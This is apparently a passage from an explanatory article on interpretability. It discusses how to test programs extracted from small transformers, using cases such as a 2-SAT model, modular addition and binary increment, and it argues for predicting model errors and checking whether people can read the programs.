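Palumbo and colleagues applied their axioms to a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT. A 2-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "$x_0$ or not $x_2$", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Each formula had ten clauses and up to five variables. The model was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

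The first layer appears to read the clauses. At the second variable of each clause, attention goes mainly to that variable and the one before it, so this position can store the whole clause. The second layer then solves the formula, and it seems to do this by trying all 32 combinations of true and false that five variables allow. Only 34 of the 512 neurons in this layer's MLP matter. Each responds to formulas that particular combinations satisfy, and strong activity in any one of these neurons makes the model answer "satisfiable". Brute force works well for five variables, although much faster algorithms for 2-SAT exist.

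The researchers described the 34 neurons in two ways. The simple description says that a neuron is active if the formula is true under any combination on its list. The other uses decision trees, because some combinations make a neuron less active. These are the rates of disagreement with the model:

| What has to agree | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the 34 neurons are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
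| The final answer | 0.29% | 1.28% |

Anyone who looked only at the answers would choose the simple lists, even though they are clearly worse at describing the neurons. One likely reason is that a single active neuron is enough for the answer "satisfiable", so a mistake about one neuron often doesn't change the answer if another is active.

The 18.2% is much higher than the error rate for a single neuron, because a formula counts as a disagreement if even one of the 34 neurons is wrong. If the mistakes were independent and evenly spread, each neuron would be wrong on only about 0.6% of formulas. All these figures are the upper ends of 95% confidence intervals. For the first layer, the program recovered every clause in every test formula, ignoring the order of the two variables in a clause. Palumbo and colleagues report this result as an error rate of at most 0.0037%, the bound the 3/$n$ rule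 gives for about 80,000 tests.

The results depend on how the researchers translated between the program and the network. To put the program's answers back into the network, they set each active neuron to 2, although they counted a neuron as active at 0.5 or above. Without this boost, the replacement changed 24.9% of the model's answers for the decision trees and 13.5% for the simple lists.

The problem is more serious in their other case study, a published explanation of how a small transformer adds numbers that wrap around. Its intermediate values are decimals, so the researchers had to decide when two values counted as equal. For one step, they treated values as equal if they had the same effect on the rest of the computation, and the explanation passed perfectly. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, it failed on essentially every input. Defining equality by later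 effects makes the test of intermediate steps much closer to a test of outputs. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and regard their axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

### Reproducing the model's mistakes

An ordinary 2-SAT solver, which is always right, would disagree with the model on about 0.24% of formulas. It would match the model at least as well as the simple lists did, and much better than the decision trees did. But it would not predict any of the model's mistakes. When a model is nearly always right, a correct program for the task matches it closely without describing anything specific to the model. Checking whether a program predicts the model's errors is a much better test. Sharkey and colleagues also recommend testing explanations by whether they predict unusual failures.

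Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023), in *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, provide a good example. They trained small transformers to add one to a binary number. For example, the model should turn 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve). By changing digits and position signals while the model was writing its answer, they worked out its method:

1. Find the last 0 in the number.
2. Copy everything before it.
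3. Write a 1 in its place.
4. Fill the remaining places with 0s.

On 1011, the model copies the first 1, writes a 1 where the 0 was, and adds two 0s. This method works for every number that contains a 0. But 111 has no 0, and the right answer, 1000, is one digit longer than the input. The description therefore predicts errors on numbers made up only of 1s, and the model got all of these wrong. It typically began with a 1 and stopped one digit too early, as in 100 instead of 1000.

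According to the paper's abstract, the reconstructed algorithm correctly predicts 91% of failures. More narrowly, the detailed results show that 91% of the failures by models trained at one learning-rate setting were answers with one 0 too few, which is what the flaw would produce. So 91% is the share of observed failures that fit the explanation, and the other 9% remain unexplained. The 100% failure rate on numbers made only of 1s is probably the stronger result, because the description identifies that class of inputs.

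Random testing would probably miss this flaw. Only one of the 65,536 binary numbers with 17 digits consists entirely of 1s, and 14,200 random tests would miss it about 80% of the time. In those cases, a program that simply adds one would pass every test and appear to describe the model perfectly.

A model that read and wrote the digits in reverse order learned a different method. It writes 0s until its first 1, then copies the rest of the number. To test this, Zhang and colleagues changed one of the 0s in the partly written answer to a 1. In about 93% of cases, the model then copied the rest correctly, as the description predicts. The altered answers were arithmetically wrong, so a program that adds one could not have predicted what the model would do with them.

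### Whether a person can understand the program

Palumbo and colleagues leave readability out of their axioms because it depends on the field and is partly subjective. Length is an obvious but imperfect measure of it. Few people could keep the 713-line program for reversing a string in mind, but a low line count can be misleading, as it is for the attention programs that call a trained parser.

Variable names can also mislead. A reader will probably assume that a variable called `open_brackets` holds the number of open brackets, even if it is only roughly proportional to that number or is wrong for deep nesting. A useful check is to replace the names with neutral ones, such as `v1`, and see whether the reader can still work out what the program does. If not, the names were part of the explanation, and their accuracy needs to be tested too.

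The biggest gap is usually a learned matrix or function that the program uses but doesn't explain. The sorting program that Huang and colleagues extracted has both. They describe the function as making a definite choice or ending the output, based on a close look at twelve sample inputs. Even if those inputs had been random, twelve successes would be compatible with an error rate of up to 22%. Their library already contains a function that picks the largest entry, but it evidently didn't fit well enough, presumably because the learned function also has to determine when the output ends.

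The sorting program is well tested, but its match accuracy was measured with the learned function in place and doesn't apply to the sentence people use to describe that function. To test the sentence, someone would have to write it as code, substitute it for the learned function and measure the match again. Until then, the readable account of the program is less well tested than the program itself, which is partly opaque.

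Some of these parts, such as a small matrix, are still much easier to inspect than raw weights, as Huang and colleagues could point out. But a function of many numbers is harder to inspect because it has too many possible inputs to list.

People can also use a program without understanding all of it. An engineer can search a long program for one particular fault, and software can prove things about C-RASP programs that nobody has read, although such proofs apply to the network only as far as the program matches it. But if the goal is for people to understand the model, the most direct test is to have them study the program and then predict the model's output on new inputs without running any code. The inputs should include some that the model gets wrong. Comparing their predictions with those of a group that saw only examples of the model's behaviour would show how much the program helped.
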